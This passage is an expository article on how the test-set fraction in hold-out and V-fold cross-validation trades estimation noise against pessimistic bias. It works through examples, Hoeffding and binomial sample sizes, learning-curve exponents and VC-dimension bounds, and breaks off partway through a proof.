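# Choosing the test-set fraction in hold-out and V-fold cross-validation: bias, variance and error bounds

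## What the estimate measures and where the test fraction enters

Cross-validation methods estimate how well a predictor learned from data will do on new data. Each method withholds some of the examples, fits the predictor to the rest and measures its errors on the withheld part. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace the practice to psychology in the early 1930s, when Larson noticed that testing a regression equation on the data used to fit it gives an overly optimistic result. The forms common today date from the 1970s.

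Hold-out and V-fold cross-validation both require the user to choose what share of the data to withhold. Withholding more makes the estimate steadier, but the predictor being tested has then learned from less data than the one the user will eventually rely on.

### Loss, risk and training error

A predictor takes the features of an example and returns a label. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution as the data. With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability of a mistake. We can't compute the risk directly because we don't know the distribution.

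The definition assumes that the examples are independent and that future examples will come from the same source, so n should count independent units. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the case of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the predictor is meant for new people, n is 30, the number of people recorded.

The obvious stand-in for risk is the training error, the average loss on the very examples that the predictor learned from. Take six examples with one feature each:

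| Feature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the class of allowed predictors consists of thresholds, which assign label 1 above some cut and label 0 below it. An empirical risk minimiser is a learning rule that picks the predictor in its class with the lowest training error. Here it puts the cut between 5 and 9 and misclassifies only the example at 2, so its training error is 1/6.

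The minimiser's training error is probably lower than its true risk. Let f* be the predictor in the class with the lowest risk, R(f*). The minimiser's training error cannot exceed the training error of f*, which equals R(f*) on average, and R(f*) cannot exceed the minimiser's true risk. So on average the training error is at most R(f*), and therefore at most the true risk.

The gap between training error and risk depends on the learning rule. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new example the label of the closest training example. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero unless two examples with identical features have different labels. If the labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to the features, every predictor has a risk of 1/2, but one-nearest-neighbour still has a training error of zero. *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation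 estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser* (Cornec, 2010) uses the same rule to show how badly training error can understate risk.

### Splitting six examples by hand

Hold-out is the simplest remedy. It splits the n examples once into a training set and a test set. The test fraction p is the share of examples in the test set, which leaves n(1−p) for training. If the split withholds the examples at 1 and 5, then p = 1/3 and one-nearest-neighbour trains on the other four. The prediction for 1 is wrong because its nearest remaining neighbour, 2, has a different label. The prediction for 5 is right because its nearest remaining neighbour, 4, has the same label, so the test error is 1/2. If the split had withheld 4 and 10 instead, the test error would have been zero.

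V-fold cross-validation cuts the data into V equal folds, makes each fold the test set once and averages the V test errors, so p = 1/V. (Many papers write k for V.) With three folds:

| Test fold | Training examples | Mistakes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 2, 4, 9, 10 | at 1 | 1/2 |
| 2, 9 | 1, 4, 5, 10 | at 2 | 1/2 |
| 4, 10 | 1, 2, 5, 9 | none | 0 |

The estimate is the average, 1/3. Leave-one-out is the extreme case V = n, in which each test set is a single example. On these data it makes mistakes at 1 and 2 and also gives 1/3, by coincidence.

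Monte Carlo cross-validation makes many independent random splits with the same p and averages their test errors. Six examples allow 15 test pairs, and the average test error over all 15 is 13/30, or about 0.43. A long Monte Carlo run would settle near that value. The three folds in the table happened to give a lower average error.

In V-fold and Monte Carlo cross-validation, an example can be used for training in one split and for testing in another. Cornec calls this crossing, and it doesn't occur in hold-out, which has only one split. Dudoit and van der Laan (2003), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment*, describe all these schemes in the same way. A split is a string of n zeros and ones, with 1 marking a test example, and a scheme is a probability distribution over such strings. Hold-out gives one string probability 1, and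 V-fold gives each of V strings probability 1/V. The test fraction p is the share of ones in a string.

### VC dimension

One-nearest-neighbour could fit the six labels perfectly, which no threshold could do. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this difference in flexibility by counting labellings. Six points on a line have 2⁶ = 64 possible labellings, but thresholds produce only 7 of them, one for each gap where the cut can fall. The shatter coefficient of a class is the largest number of different labellings it can produce on n points. Its VC dimension d is the largest n for which it can label some arrangement of n points in every possible way.

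Thresholds have d = 1. A single point can get either label, but with two points no threshold gives 1 to the left one and 0 to the right one. Straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side, have d = 3. They can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but they cannot produce every labelling of any four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

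A linear classifier with a free threshold has a VC dimension one larger than its number of features, so on 9 features d = 10. It cannot be higher because, by Radon's theorem, any 11 points in nine-dimensional space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane separates such groups. One-nearest-neighbour has infinite VC dimension because it can reproduce any labelling of any number of distinct points.

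### A thousand examples and three targets

For example, a user might have 1,000 labelled examples and a linear classifier on 9 features, so n = 1,000 and d = 10. The theory usually assumes the learning rule is an empirical risk minimiser, but in practice people tend to fit something like logistic regression, which minimises a smoother loss.

With p = 0.2, hold-out trains one classifier on 800 examples and tests it on the other 200. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, using each of the 1,000 examples once for testing. Leave-one-out trains 1,000 classifiers on 999 examples each. Most users then discard all these classifiers and train once more on all 1,000 examples. None of the three schemes tests the resulting full-sample predictor.

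So it is not obvious what the reported number is an estimate of. There are three candidates:

- F, the risk of the full-sample predictor;
- S, the average risk of the predictors actually fitted in the splits;
- μ(n(1−p)), where μ(m) is the expected risk after training on m random examples. As a function of m, μ is the learning curve.

F and S depend on which 1,000 examples the user collected, whereas each value of the learning curve is a fixed number for a given learning rule and distribution.

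A user who retrains on all the data and uses the resulting classifier needs F, while one who keeps the hold-out classifier needs S, which for a single split is that classifier's risk. S is also right for someone who keeps all five classifiers from five folds and sends each new case to one of them at random, but not for a majority vote of the five, which is a different predictor with its own risk. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, construct confidence intervals for S, which they call "k-fold test error".

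Someone comparing learning methods cares about the learning curve, which gives a method's expected risk at each training size. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) complain that researchers often write "logistic regression performs well on this problem" after testing one fitted model on one hold-out set, which is evidence about that model only. They prove that a test treating the learning method as a black box can reveal little about its expected risk at a given training size unless the data set is many times larger than that size, but a hold-out set of reasonable size is enough to assess one fitted model.

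The expected value of the estimate is μ(n(1−p)), the method's average error over training sets of the reduced size. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) defines the target of cross-validation in the same way, but uses p for the training share. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) likewise warns that the estimate concerns this average, and not necessarily the error of the predictor in hand.

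The estimate can reveal little about the predictor in hand. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show this for least-squares regression with Gaussian noise and squared loss. Once the features are fixed, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals. F depends on the labels only through the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends on the labels only through the residuals. The estimate therefore carries no information about whether F is above or below its average for these features. Cross-validation on a second set of labels for the same features would estimate F just as well.

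The result is exact only in that setting, and it matters most when there are many features relative to examples. Bates and colleagues add that if the number of features stays fixed while n grows, the difference between the full-sample risk and its expectation is of smaller order than 1/√n, the scale of the estimate's noise. With 9 features and 1,000 examples, the user is probably close to that case.

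### Splitting the error in two

Suppose the user retrains and wants F. Write T for the hold-out or cross-validation estimate. Its error then splits in two:

T − F = (T − S) + (S − F)

T − S is measurement error, which arises because the predictors are tested on a finite test set instead of the whole distribution. S − F is substitution error, which arises because the user tested some predictors and will use another. Cornec's proof of his main bound starts from this split.

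Measurement error has mean zero, so it adds variance to the estimate but no bias. Once the training set of a split is fixed, the predictor is fixed too, and the test examples are fresh draws that were not used to fit it, so its expected test error equals its risk. Averaging over splits keeps the mean error at zero, even though the splits share data and their test errors depend on one another. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) explains that this argument requires only that the user choose the splits without looking at the data.

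Substitution error does not average out in the same way. It has three pieces, which match the steps between estimate and full-sample risk that Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, sets out in a diagram:

S − F = [S − μ(n(1−p))] + [μ(n(1−p)) − μ(n)] + [μ(n) − F]

The middle bracket is the bias, a constant equal to the drop in the learning curve between n(1−p) and n examples. It is usually positive, because more data usually help, and a positive bias makes the estimate pessimistic. However, Arlot and Celisse note that for some distributions the risk of one-nearest-neighbour rises with more data.

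The bias and variance discussed here are those of the error estimate, which Baygin and colleagues warn against confusing with those of the learner. A large test set can precisely measure the average error of even a very erratic learner.

Increasing the test fraction p reduces one error and increases the other. In a single split, T − S averages over np test examples, so its scatter shrinks as p grows. But the classifier then trains on fewer examples, n(1−p), so the learning-curve gap widens. With n = 1000, p = 0.5 leaves 500 examples for training and 500 for testing, while p = 0.05 leaves 950 for training and 50 for testing.

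The gap can be small. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) simulates linear regression with 10 features and 90 examples, using repeated random splits into 80 training and 10 test examples. The cross-validation estimate of mean absolute error averaged 0.859, compared with 0.851 for the predictor trained on all 90 examples. This difference was negligible relative to the variability of the estimate.

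If the user keeps the hold-out classifier, S is the target and there is no substitution error. A large p then harms the classifier instead of the estimate, because the classifier has learned from only 800 of the 1,000 available examples.

The two outer brackets have mean zero but are random, because S and F each vary around their own point on the learning curve. They may partly cancel, and Dudoit and van der Laan give a heuristic argument that crossing helps them do so. The argument assumes that the excess risk of a learned predictor is roughly an average of small contributions, one from each training example. A single split omits the contributions of the withheld examples. With V folds, each example is used for training in V − 1 of the V splits, so averaging over the splits gives every contribution the same weight as in the full sample, and only higher-order terms remain. The argument doesn't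 help for squared loss, because the first-order contributions are already zero.

In the regression setting of Bates and colleagues, where T and F become uncorrelated as examples and features grow together, the expected squared error has three terms:

E(T − F)² ≈ [μ(n(1−p)) − μ(n)]² + Var(T) + Var(F)

The choice of p affects the squared bias and the variance of T. It does not affect Var(F), which is the variance due to the random draw of the user's one training sample.

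## What a larger test set gains and what it costs

With a single hold-out split, moving an example from the training set to the test set makes the measured error less noisy but the classifier slightly worse. The noise is easier to calculate because it depends only on the size of the test set and how much the loss varies between examples.

### How precise a test error is

Once training has finished, the classifier is fixed. Write R for its risk and s² for the variance of its loss on one new example. The test error is the average of np independent losses. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the losses has variance np·s², and dividing the sum by np divides its variance by (np)²:

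Var(test error) = np·s²/(np)² = s²/(np)

The square root, s/√(np), is the standard error. With the 0–1 loss, the classifier gets each test example wrong with probability R, so the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution and s² = R(1−R). If the classifier in the running example has a risk of 0.155 and the user tests it on 200 examples, the standard error is √(0.155 × 0.845/200), or about 0.026. For roughly 95% of test sets of this size, the test error is within 0.05 of the risk, so the user might well see 11% or 20% instead of 15.5%.

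The formula contains R, which the user doesn't know. Hoeffding's inequality does without it. For any loss between 0 and 1,

P(|test error − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2npε²)

Let D be the sum, over the test examples, of the loss minus R. For any λ > 0, the test error exceeds R by at least ε exactly when exp(λD) ≥ exp(λnpε). By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most the expected value of exp(λD) divided by exp(λnpε). Because the losses are independent, that expected value is a product of np factors, one per test example, and each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore exp(np(λ²/8 − λε)). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2npε²). The same bound holds for the probability that the test error falls below R by at least ε, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

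Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives np = ln(40)/(2ε²), or about 1.84/ε². The table compares these test sizes with those given by the binomial standard error, using 1.96 standard errors on each side.

| Precision at 95% confidence | Hoeffding, any risk | Binomial, risk 0.5 | Binomial, risk 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 738 | 385 | 202 |
| ±0.03 | 2,050 | 1,068 | 560 |
| ±0.02 | 4,612 | 2,401 | 1,258 |
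| ±0.01 | 18,445 | 9,604 | 5,032 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many test examples. A user with 1,000 examples who wants Hoeffding's guarantee of ±0.05 must withhold 738 and train on 262. No split of 1,000 examples gives ±0.02 by any column. Hoeffding's inequality requires more test examples than the binomial calculation partly because it must hold at a risk of 0.5, where the variance is greatest, and partly because it is loose even there. For planning, the binomial column nearest the expected risk is more realistic.

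All these formulas depend on the share p only through np, the number of test examples. With a million examples, withholding 1% leaves 10,000 for testing, and Hoeffding's inequality already gives ±0.014. Withholding 20% would narrow that to ±0.003, a precision few users need. With a small data set, even a share that seems large enough can give a nearly useless test set. Withholding 15% of 120 examples leaves only 18 for testing, and at a risk of 0.155 the standard error is 0.085. Baygin and colleagues warn that in small biomedical cohorts a few cases can change the measured performance substantially.

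### Why low error rates need more test examples

Relative precision matters more at low error rates, because an interval of ±0.02 is useful around a risk of 0.155 but nearly worthless around 0.01. The standard error divided by R is √((1−R)/(npR)), which for small R is about 1/√(npR), where npR is the expected number of mistakes. A hundred mistakes therefore give a relative standard error of about 10%, whether the test set has 1,000 examples or 100,000.

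*What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) calculates how many test characters are needed in handwriting recognition. If recognisers have an error rate of about 1%, then 10,000 independent test characters guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is no worse than 1.25 times the measured rate of the best recogniser. A difference between two recognisers is significant if it is at least 0.3 times the error rate. A binomial calculation with 100 mistakes gives a factor of about 1.18, so 1.25 is somewhat cautious. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 240,000 characters for a factor of 1.25, because it does not take into account that the loss varies little when mistakes are rare.

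Guyon and colleagues suggest collecting the 10,000 characters by taking 100 from each of 100 writers. If the recogniser is meant for new writers, treating these as 10,000 independent examples seems too generous, because the independent units are then the 100 writers.

"Plus or minus two standard errors" also fails when mistakes are rare, because the binomial distribution is then lopsided. 37steps' *error in error* gives the usual condition, that the number of test examples, np, times the error rate should be at least 10. A risk of 0.155 meets it with 65 test examples, but a risk of 0.01 needs 1,000. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the estimated standard error is zero. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, mention accuracies reported as "1.00 ± 0.0" as a form of overconfidence. They use the exact binomial bound instead, which is the largest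 risk at which the classifier would still have a 5% chance of making so few mistakes. For zero mistakes in 200 examples, this is the q that solves (1−q)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 0.015.

### The learning curve and the pessimistic bias

Kääriäinen and Langford also object that a test set "wastes examples" that the learner might have needed. If the user plans to retrain on all n examples, this waste is the pessimistic bias μ(n(1−p)) − μ(n), the drop in the learning curve between the two training sizes. The bias grows faster than p because learning curves are usually steeper at small training sizes. In the running example, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the training set from 900 to 800, which may hardly matter, whereas raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts it from 300 to 200.

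The user can estimate the learning curve by training on several smaller sizes. With 1,000 examples, this could go as follows:

1. Withhold 200 examples at random.
2. Train on 100, 200, 400 and 800 of the rest, with each smaller set contained in the next.
3. Measure all four classifiers on the same 200 test examples.
4. Repeat with new random splits and average the results at each size.
5. Fit a curve such as μ(t) = c + A·t^(−b), where t is the training size and c the risk that remains with unlimited data, and read off the bias for any p.

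Using the same test examples at each training size makes the differences between sizes less noisy, because an example that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for the others. Repeating the measurement also matters, since one measurement on 200 examples has a standard error of about 0.03. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves, used 25 splits. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) draws the curve through only three points, from leave-one-out, five-fold and two-fold cross-validation. On 1,000 examples, these train on 999, 800 and 500. Leave-one-out almost removes the need to extrapolate, but it takes 999 more fits than a single hold-out.

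Yan and colleagues tested the assumption of a smooth, falling curve on curves from 24 learners. In about 14% of the curves, they found statistically significant departures, where either the error rose with more data or the gains failed to diminish. The rate was 5.3% for logistic regression and 5.7% for linear support vector machines, but 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis. One known cause is a peak in the error when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. With 9 features, that happens at a training size far below any the user would consider here.

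### Two curves for the same thousand examples

The final risk alone doesn't determine the best split. Consider two made-up learning curves for the linear classifier:

- fast curve: μ(t) = 0.15 + 5/t
- slow curve: μ(t) = 0.10 + 1.74/√t

Both curves give a risk of 0.155 at t = 1,000, but the classifier has nearly finished learning on the fast curve, while more data would still help a good deal on the slow one. Training on 800 examples gives risks of 0.156 on the fast curve and 0.162 on the slow one, a difference too small to detect with a single test set of 200. Training on 100 gives 0.200 and 0.274, so we can tell which curve applies from the small training sizes.

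Adding the squared bias to the variance gives a mean squared error:

[μ(n(1−p)) − μ(n)]² + s²/(np)

The next table gives the bias, the standard error (SE) and the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which is the square root of the mean squared error. The variance s² is μ(1−μ), with μ taken at the reduced training size, so it rises slightly as the classifier gets worse. The calculation ignores how individual classifiers vary around the learning curve.

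| p | Train / test | Fast: bias | Fast: SE | Fast: RMS | Slow: bias | Slow: SE | Slow: RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 / 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0362 | 0.0362 | 0.0030 | 0.0365 | 0.0366 |
| 0.2 | 800 / 200 | 0.0013 | 0.0257 | 0.0257 | 0.0065 | 0.0260 | 0.0268 |
| 0.3 | 700 / 300 | 0.0021 | 0.0210 | 0.0211 | 0.0107 | 0.0215 | 0.0240 |
| 0.4 | 600 / 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0183 | 0.0186 | 0.0160 | 0.0188 | 0.0247 |
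| 0.5 | 500 / 500 | 0.0050 | 0.0164 | 0.0171 | 0.0228 | 0.0171 | 0.0285 |
| 0.6 | 400 / 600 | 0.0075 | 0.0151 | 0.0168 | 0.0320 | 0.0159 | 0.0357 |
| 0.7 | 300 / 700 | 0.0117 | 0.0141 | 0.0183 | 0.0454 | 0.0151 | 0.0479 |
| 0.8 | 200 / 800 | 0.0200 | 0.0134 | 0.0241 | 0.0680 | 0.0147 | 0.0696 |

The RMS error is lowest near p = 0.6 on the fast curve (0.58 on a finer grid) and near p = 1/3 on the slow one. Up to p = 0.2, noise makes up nearly all the error on both curves. When only a fifth of the data is withheld, the RMS error is about 50% above its minimum on the fast curve and 12% above it on the slow one.

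Both minima are shallow. A user who doesn't know which curve applies could choose p = 0.4 and be within 11% of the best RMS error either way. Making p too large increases the error more on the slow curve, where p = 0.7 doubles it.

These values of p optimise the risk estimate, not the classifier. They assume that the user afterwards retrains on all 1,000 examples and uses the retrained classifier, so withholding data affects only the accuracy of the estimate. A user who keeps the hold-out classifier instead has to decide how much extra risk to accept for a more precise estimate. At p = 0.6, that classifier has an expected risk of 0.1625 on the fast curve and 0.187 on the slow one, compared with 0.155 after retraining.

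### How the best share changes with n

The two curves differ in how quickly the excess risk, the part that more data would remove, shrinks. Suppose the excess risk after t examples is A·t^(−b), and treat s² as a constant. The bias is then A·n^(−b)·[(1−p)^(−b) − 1]. Multiplying the mean squared error by n doesn't change which p is best, and gives

A²·n^(1−2b)·[(1−p)^(−b) − 1]² + s²/p

The sample size now appears only in the factor n^(1−2b), which weights the bias against the noise. If b is greater than 1/2, this weight shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the best p tends to 1. If b equals 1/2, the weight is always 1 and the best p doesn't depend on n. If b is less than 1/2, the weight grows without limit and the best p tends to 0. The noise shrinks like 1/√n, so the best share of the data to use for testing grows with n only if the bias shrinks faster than that.

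Setting the derivative to zero gives the rates:

| Exponent | Best test share as n grows | Number of training examples | Number of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| b > 1/2 | tends to 1 | of order n^(2/(2b+1)) | nearly all |
| b = 1/2 | constant | fixed share | fixed share |
| b < 1/2 | tends to 0, like n^(−(1−2b)/3) | nearly all | of order n^((2+2b)/3) |

Even when the best share tends to zero, the number of test examples keeps growing.

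For b = 1, the exponent of the fast curve, the best split has a simple form:

p/(1−p) = (n·s²/(2A²))^(1/3)

With A = 5 and n = 1,000, the best ratio of test to training examples is about 1.4 to 1. With a million examples it is nearly 14 to 1, which means training on about 68,000 and testing on 932,000. The best training-set size grows like n^(2/3). On the slow curve, where b = 1/2, the best test share stays close to a third, falling to about 0.30 for very large n because s² falls slightly as the classifier improves.

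In *On Optimal Data Split for Generalization Estimation and Model Selection*, Larsen and Goutte (1999) found the n^(2/3) rate in a very simple problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian variable. They called it surprising that most data should go to testing. In simulations with 4 to 64 examples, the best test share rose slowly as the sample size grew, and the error curves flattened, so a wide range of shares came close to the best. They saw the same pattern when fitting a linear filter to time series.

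For linear regression with k Gaussian features, Dubbs (2021) derived the best number of training examples exactly, as the root of a quartic equation. Its leading term for large n is (k² + 2k)^(1/3)·n^(2/3). The general formula above gives almost the same answer, k^(2/3)·n^(2/3). Here the excess squared loss is about σ²k/t, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, so A = σ²k, and the loss has variance s² = 2σ⁴. The extra 2k in Dubbs's formula comes from the scatter of fitted predictors around the learning curve, which the general formula leaves out. With 9 features, it raises the leading term by only 7%.

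Dubbs, however, minimises the expected squared difference between the test error and σ², the error of a perfect predictor, and Larsen and Goutte likewise aim at the lowest risk that the model class can reach. Someone who retrains wants the risk of the full-sample predictor, which is higher. The choice of target doesn't affect the leading term, because the best training set becomes a vanishing share of the data and the excess risk at n is then negligible next to that at the training size. It does matter at moderate n. For 1,000 examples and 9 features, Dubbs's equation gives about 360 examples for training, or p = 0.64, while aiming at the full-sample risk gives roughly p = 0.70 because the bias to avoid is smaller.

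The leading term is also inaccurate at ordinary sample sizes. It gives 463 training examples in that case instead of 360, and Dubbs reports that with 10 features it comes within 1% of a more accurate expansion only at about 27 million examples. He used the equation and the dimensions of six real data sets to calculate the best training share for each. The shares ranged from 24%, for 11,934 examples with 16 features, to 89%, for 372 examples with 107 features. Nobody can check these shares against the real data, because the true noise variance that the test error is supposed to match is unknown.

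Dubbs (2025), in *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression*, shows that adding a ridge penalty of any size, which shrinks the coefficients, leaves the first two terms of the formula unchanged. He expects the n^(2/3) rate to hold for linear models generally but leaves open whether it holds for trees and deep networks. The calculation with A·t^(−b) suggests that the rate depends on b and is n^(2/3) only when b = 1.

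### Which exponents occur in practice

Measured exponents fall on both sides of 1/2. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 members of a graduate course fit curves of the form c + A·t^(−b) on 18 data sets with 303 to 53,940 rows. Each person made one 80/20 split per data set and trained on seven nested subsets, from 1% of the training examples to all of them. Among the fits that described the data reasonably well, the median exponent b was 0.495 overall, 0.83 for linear and logistic models, 0.48 for boosting and 0.325 for random forests.

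Taken literally, these medians imply that the best test share rises with n for a linear classifier, hardly changes for boosting, and falls by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in data for random forests. But the exponents are rough. Each fit estimates three parameters from seven points, and different people following the same protocol got exponents that varied by about 14%. Ding also measured classification error by the area under the ROC curve, which scores how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. The binomial variance doesn't apply to that measure, and its exponent may differ from that of the 0–1 loss.

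Larger data sets have given smaller exponents. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained boosted trees and neural networks on eight tabular data sets, with training sizes from 10,000 to about ten million. The exponents ranged from 0.006 to 0.34, all in the regime where the best test share tends to zero. Most of the test sets came from a later period than the training data, so the curves partly reflect a changing distribution, which the calculation doesn't account for. The test sets held 37,000 to 600,000 examples, about 0.3% to 6% of the data.

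For a linear classifier with 9 features and 1,000 examples, Ding's results suggest the fast curve, since half of the exponents for linear and logistic models lay between 0.51 and 0.87. If the user makes only one split and retrains afterwards, a test share of 0.4 to 0.5 is then probably better for measuring the risk than the usual 0.2. Rotating the folds changes this calculation because every example is then used for testing, even when each test set is small.

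## A guarantee for both errors, using the VC dimension

To choose a test share from the formulas above, the user must first estimate a learning curve. Bounds based on the VC dimension avoid this step by assuming the worst learning curve that the class of predictors allows. Cornec proved such bounds for hold-out and cross-validation. They limit the whole error T − F, so they cover both the noise of the test set and the effect of training on fewer examples. They hold for any distribution if the examples are independent, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the learning rule is an empirical risk minimiser over a class with VC dimension d.

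Because the bounds are so general, they are very loose. For 1,000 examples and d = 10, Cornec's bounds don't rule out any error. They are more useful for showing how the test share should change as the class becomes more flexible.

### Earlier guarantees

Bounds of this kind, which hold for every distribution, date from the 1970s. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, studied rules that label a new example by looking only at its k nearest training examples. For a hold-out test set of s examples, they proved

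E(T − F)² ≤ 1/(2s) + 2sk/n

The term 1/(2s) accounts for the noise of the test set, and 2sk/n accounts for the missing training data. Withholding s examples can change the label predicted for a new example only if one of its k nearest neighbours is among them, which has probability at most sk/n. The bound is smallest at s = ½√(n/k). For the one-nearest-neighbour rule and 1,000 examples, the best test set has 16 examples, or p = 0.016, and the root-mean-square error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.25.

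Devroye and Wagner also bounded the probability of a large error. This bound falls exponentially with n only if s is a fixed share of n, so a test set of order √n is too small for this purpose. In their analysis, the best share therefore depends on which measure of error the user wants to control.

They also proved an exponential bound for leave-one-out, but it depends on how many points can share the same nearest neighbour. Their simple upper limit for this number in nine dimensions is 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682. With that value and n = 1,000, the bound is above 1 for every possible deviation.

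These results work because each training example affects only the predictions near it. But in a linear classifier, one example can shift the whole boundary. Holden (1996), in *PAC-like Upper Bounds for the Sample Complexity of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, used the VC dimension instead. Holden's results covered two particular algorithms, and only in the realisable case, where some predictor in the class makes no mistakes. According to Cornec, Holden's bounds for V-fold cross-validation were V times worse than those for hold-out.

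In *Cross-Validation for Binary Classification by Real-Valued Functions*, Anthony and Holden (1998) analysed hold-out and cross-validation for classifiers that threshold a real-valued output, and applied the results to certain neural networks. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) explain in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* that this work took the kind of guarantee others had proved for leave-one-out and extended it to V folds. Cornec contributed a single argument that covers many splitting schemes without the realisable assumption.

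### Counting labellings

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a predictor fixed in advance. Empirical risk minimisation uses the training examples to choose the predictor, so we need a bound on the gap between training error and risk that holds for every predictor in the class at once.

For a finite class of N predictors, we can add up the failure probabilities of the individual predictors. With m training examples, the probability that some predictor's risk exceeds its training error by ε or more is therefore at most N·exp(−2mε²). At 95% confidence and m = 1,000, the gap is at most 0.039 for one predictor and 0.062 for a class of 100. The bound on the gap depends on N only through log N, so even large classes increase it fairly little.

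A linear classifier has infinitely many possible boundaries, but on a finite set of points most of them produce the same labels. The standard proof uses this fact in three steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of m examples from the same distribution. The average error on the second sample equals the risk, so the largest expected gap between risk and training error is at most the largest expected gap between the two samples' errors.
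2. Pair the examples of the two samples and swap the members of each pair at random. This doesn't change the distribution of the gap, because all 2m examples come from the same source.
3. On these 2m points, the class can produce no more labellings than its shatter coefficient for 2m points, written S(2m). The maximum over infinitely many predictors is therefore a maximum over at most S(2m) sums of random signs.

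For the 0–1 loss, this gives

expected largest gap ≤ √(2·ln S(2m)/m)

The VC dimension d limits the shatter coefficient through the inequality S(m) ≤ (m+1)^d. Thresholds on a line have d = 1 and reach this limit exactly, producing 7 labellings of six points. For d = 10 and 2,000 points, the inequality allows about 10³³ of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible labellings. The natural logarithm of 10³³ is about 76, so with m = 1,000 the bound on the expected gap is √(2 × 76/1,000), or 0.39.

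In *A Relationship Between Cross-Validation and Vapnik Bounds on Generalization of Learning Machines*, Klęsk used the same tools to predict the result of cross-validation without running it. For a class of 100 predictors, three folds and 1,000 examples, the formula puts the cross-validation result within 0.38 of a bound computed from the training error, with a probability of at least 0.93. But the proof treats the folds as independent, although they are random splits of the same data. Adding up the failure probabilities would fix the proof but lower the confidence somewhat.

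### The two theorems

Cornec gives separate theorems for hold-out and for symmetric schemes, in which each example is equally likely to be in the training set. V-fold cross-validation and leave-one-out are symmetric, and so is Monte Carlo cross-validation averaged over all possible splits.

For hold-out, the theorem (4.10 in the paper) is

P(|T − F| ≥ ε) ≤ 8·(2n(1−p)+1)^(4d)·exp(−2n(1−p)ε²/25) + 2·exp(−2npε²/25)

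The left-hand term comes from the training set and the right-hand term from the test set.

For symmetric schemes, the theorem (4.5) is P(|T − F| ≥ ε) ≤ B + M, with

B = 5·(2n(1−p)+1)^(4d/(1−p))·exp(−nε²/64)

M = the smaller of exp(−2npε²/25) and (16/ε)·√(d·(ln(2n(1−p)+1)+4)/(n(1−p)))

(Cornec writes V for M, but here V is the number of folds.) B accounts for training on fewer examples, and M accounts for measuring on a finite test set. The second expression inside M doesn't contain the test-set size. For V-fold cross-validation, Cornec also proves a bound with a sharper measurement term that partly accounts for the averaging over folds.

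Both theorems require very large data sets. Suppose the user has d = 10, holds out a fifth of the data and wants T within 0.05 of F with 95% confidence. As printed, the hold-out theorem requires about 4 million examples, and the theorem for symmetric schemes requires about 22 million for five-fold cross-validation. Hoeffding's inequality required only 738 test examples for a classifier fixed in advance.

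The number for five folds is larger because of the constants 25 and 64, which reflect how finely each proof divides the allowed error, so it doesn't mean that rotating the folds does harm. When Cornec compares the two theorems without these constants, the training term for rotated folds becomes much smaller than the one for hold-out as n grows with p fixed. With the printed constants, the term for rotated folds is larger for any p below about 0.8. Cornec warns that such arguments are questionable if the bounds are loose.

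### How the proof works

If T exceeds F by 5ε, then either the measurement error T − S is at least ε, or the substitution error S − F is at least 4ε. The proof bounds the probability of each case separately.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the measurement error. In one split, the probability that the test error exceeds the predictor's risk by ε is at most exp(−2npε²). The same bound holds for the average over several splits, even though the splits share data. Hoeffding's proof bounds the expected value of exp(λX), where X is the test error minus the risk, and because the exponential function is convex, exp(λ × the average of X) is at most the average of exp(λX) over the splits. This argument doesn't improve the bound when we average, so five-fold cross-validation gets the same term as a single test set of 200.

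For the substitution error, take one split with training size m = n(1−p). Let g be the predictor learned from it, r the training error on those m examples, and f* the predictor in the class with the lowest risk. Then

R(g) − R(f*) = [R(g) − r(g)] + [r(g) − r(f*)] + [r(f*) − R(f*)]

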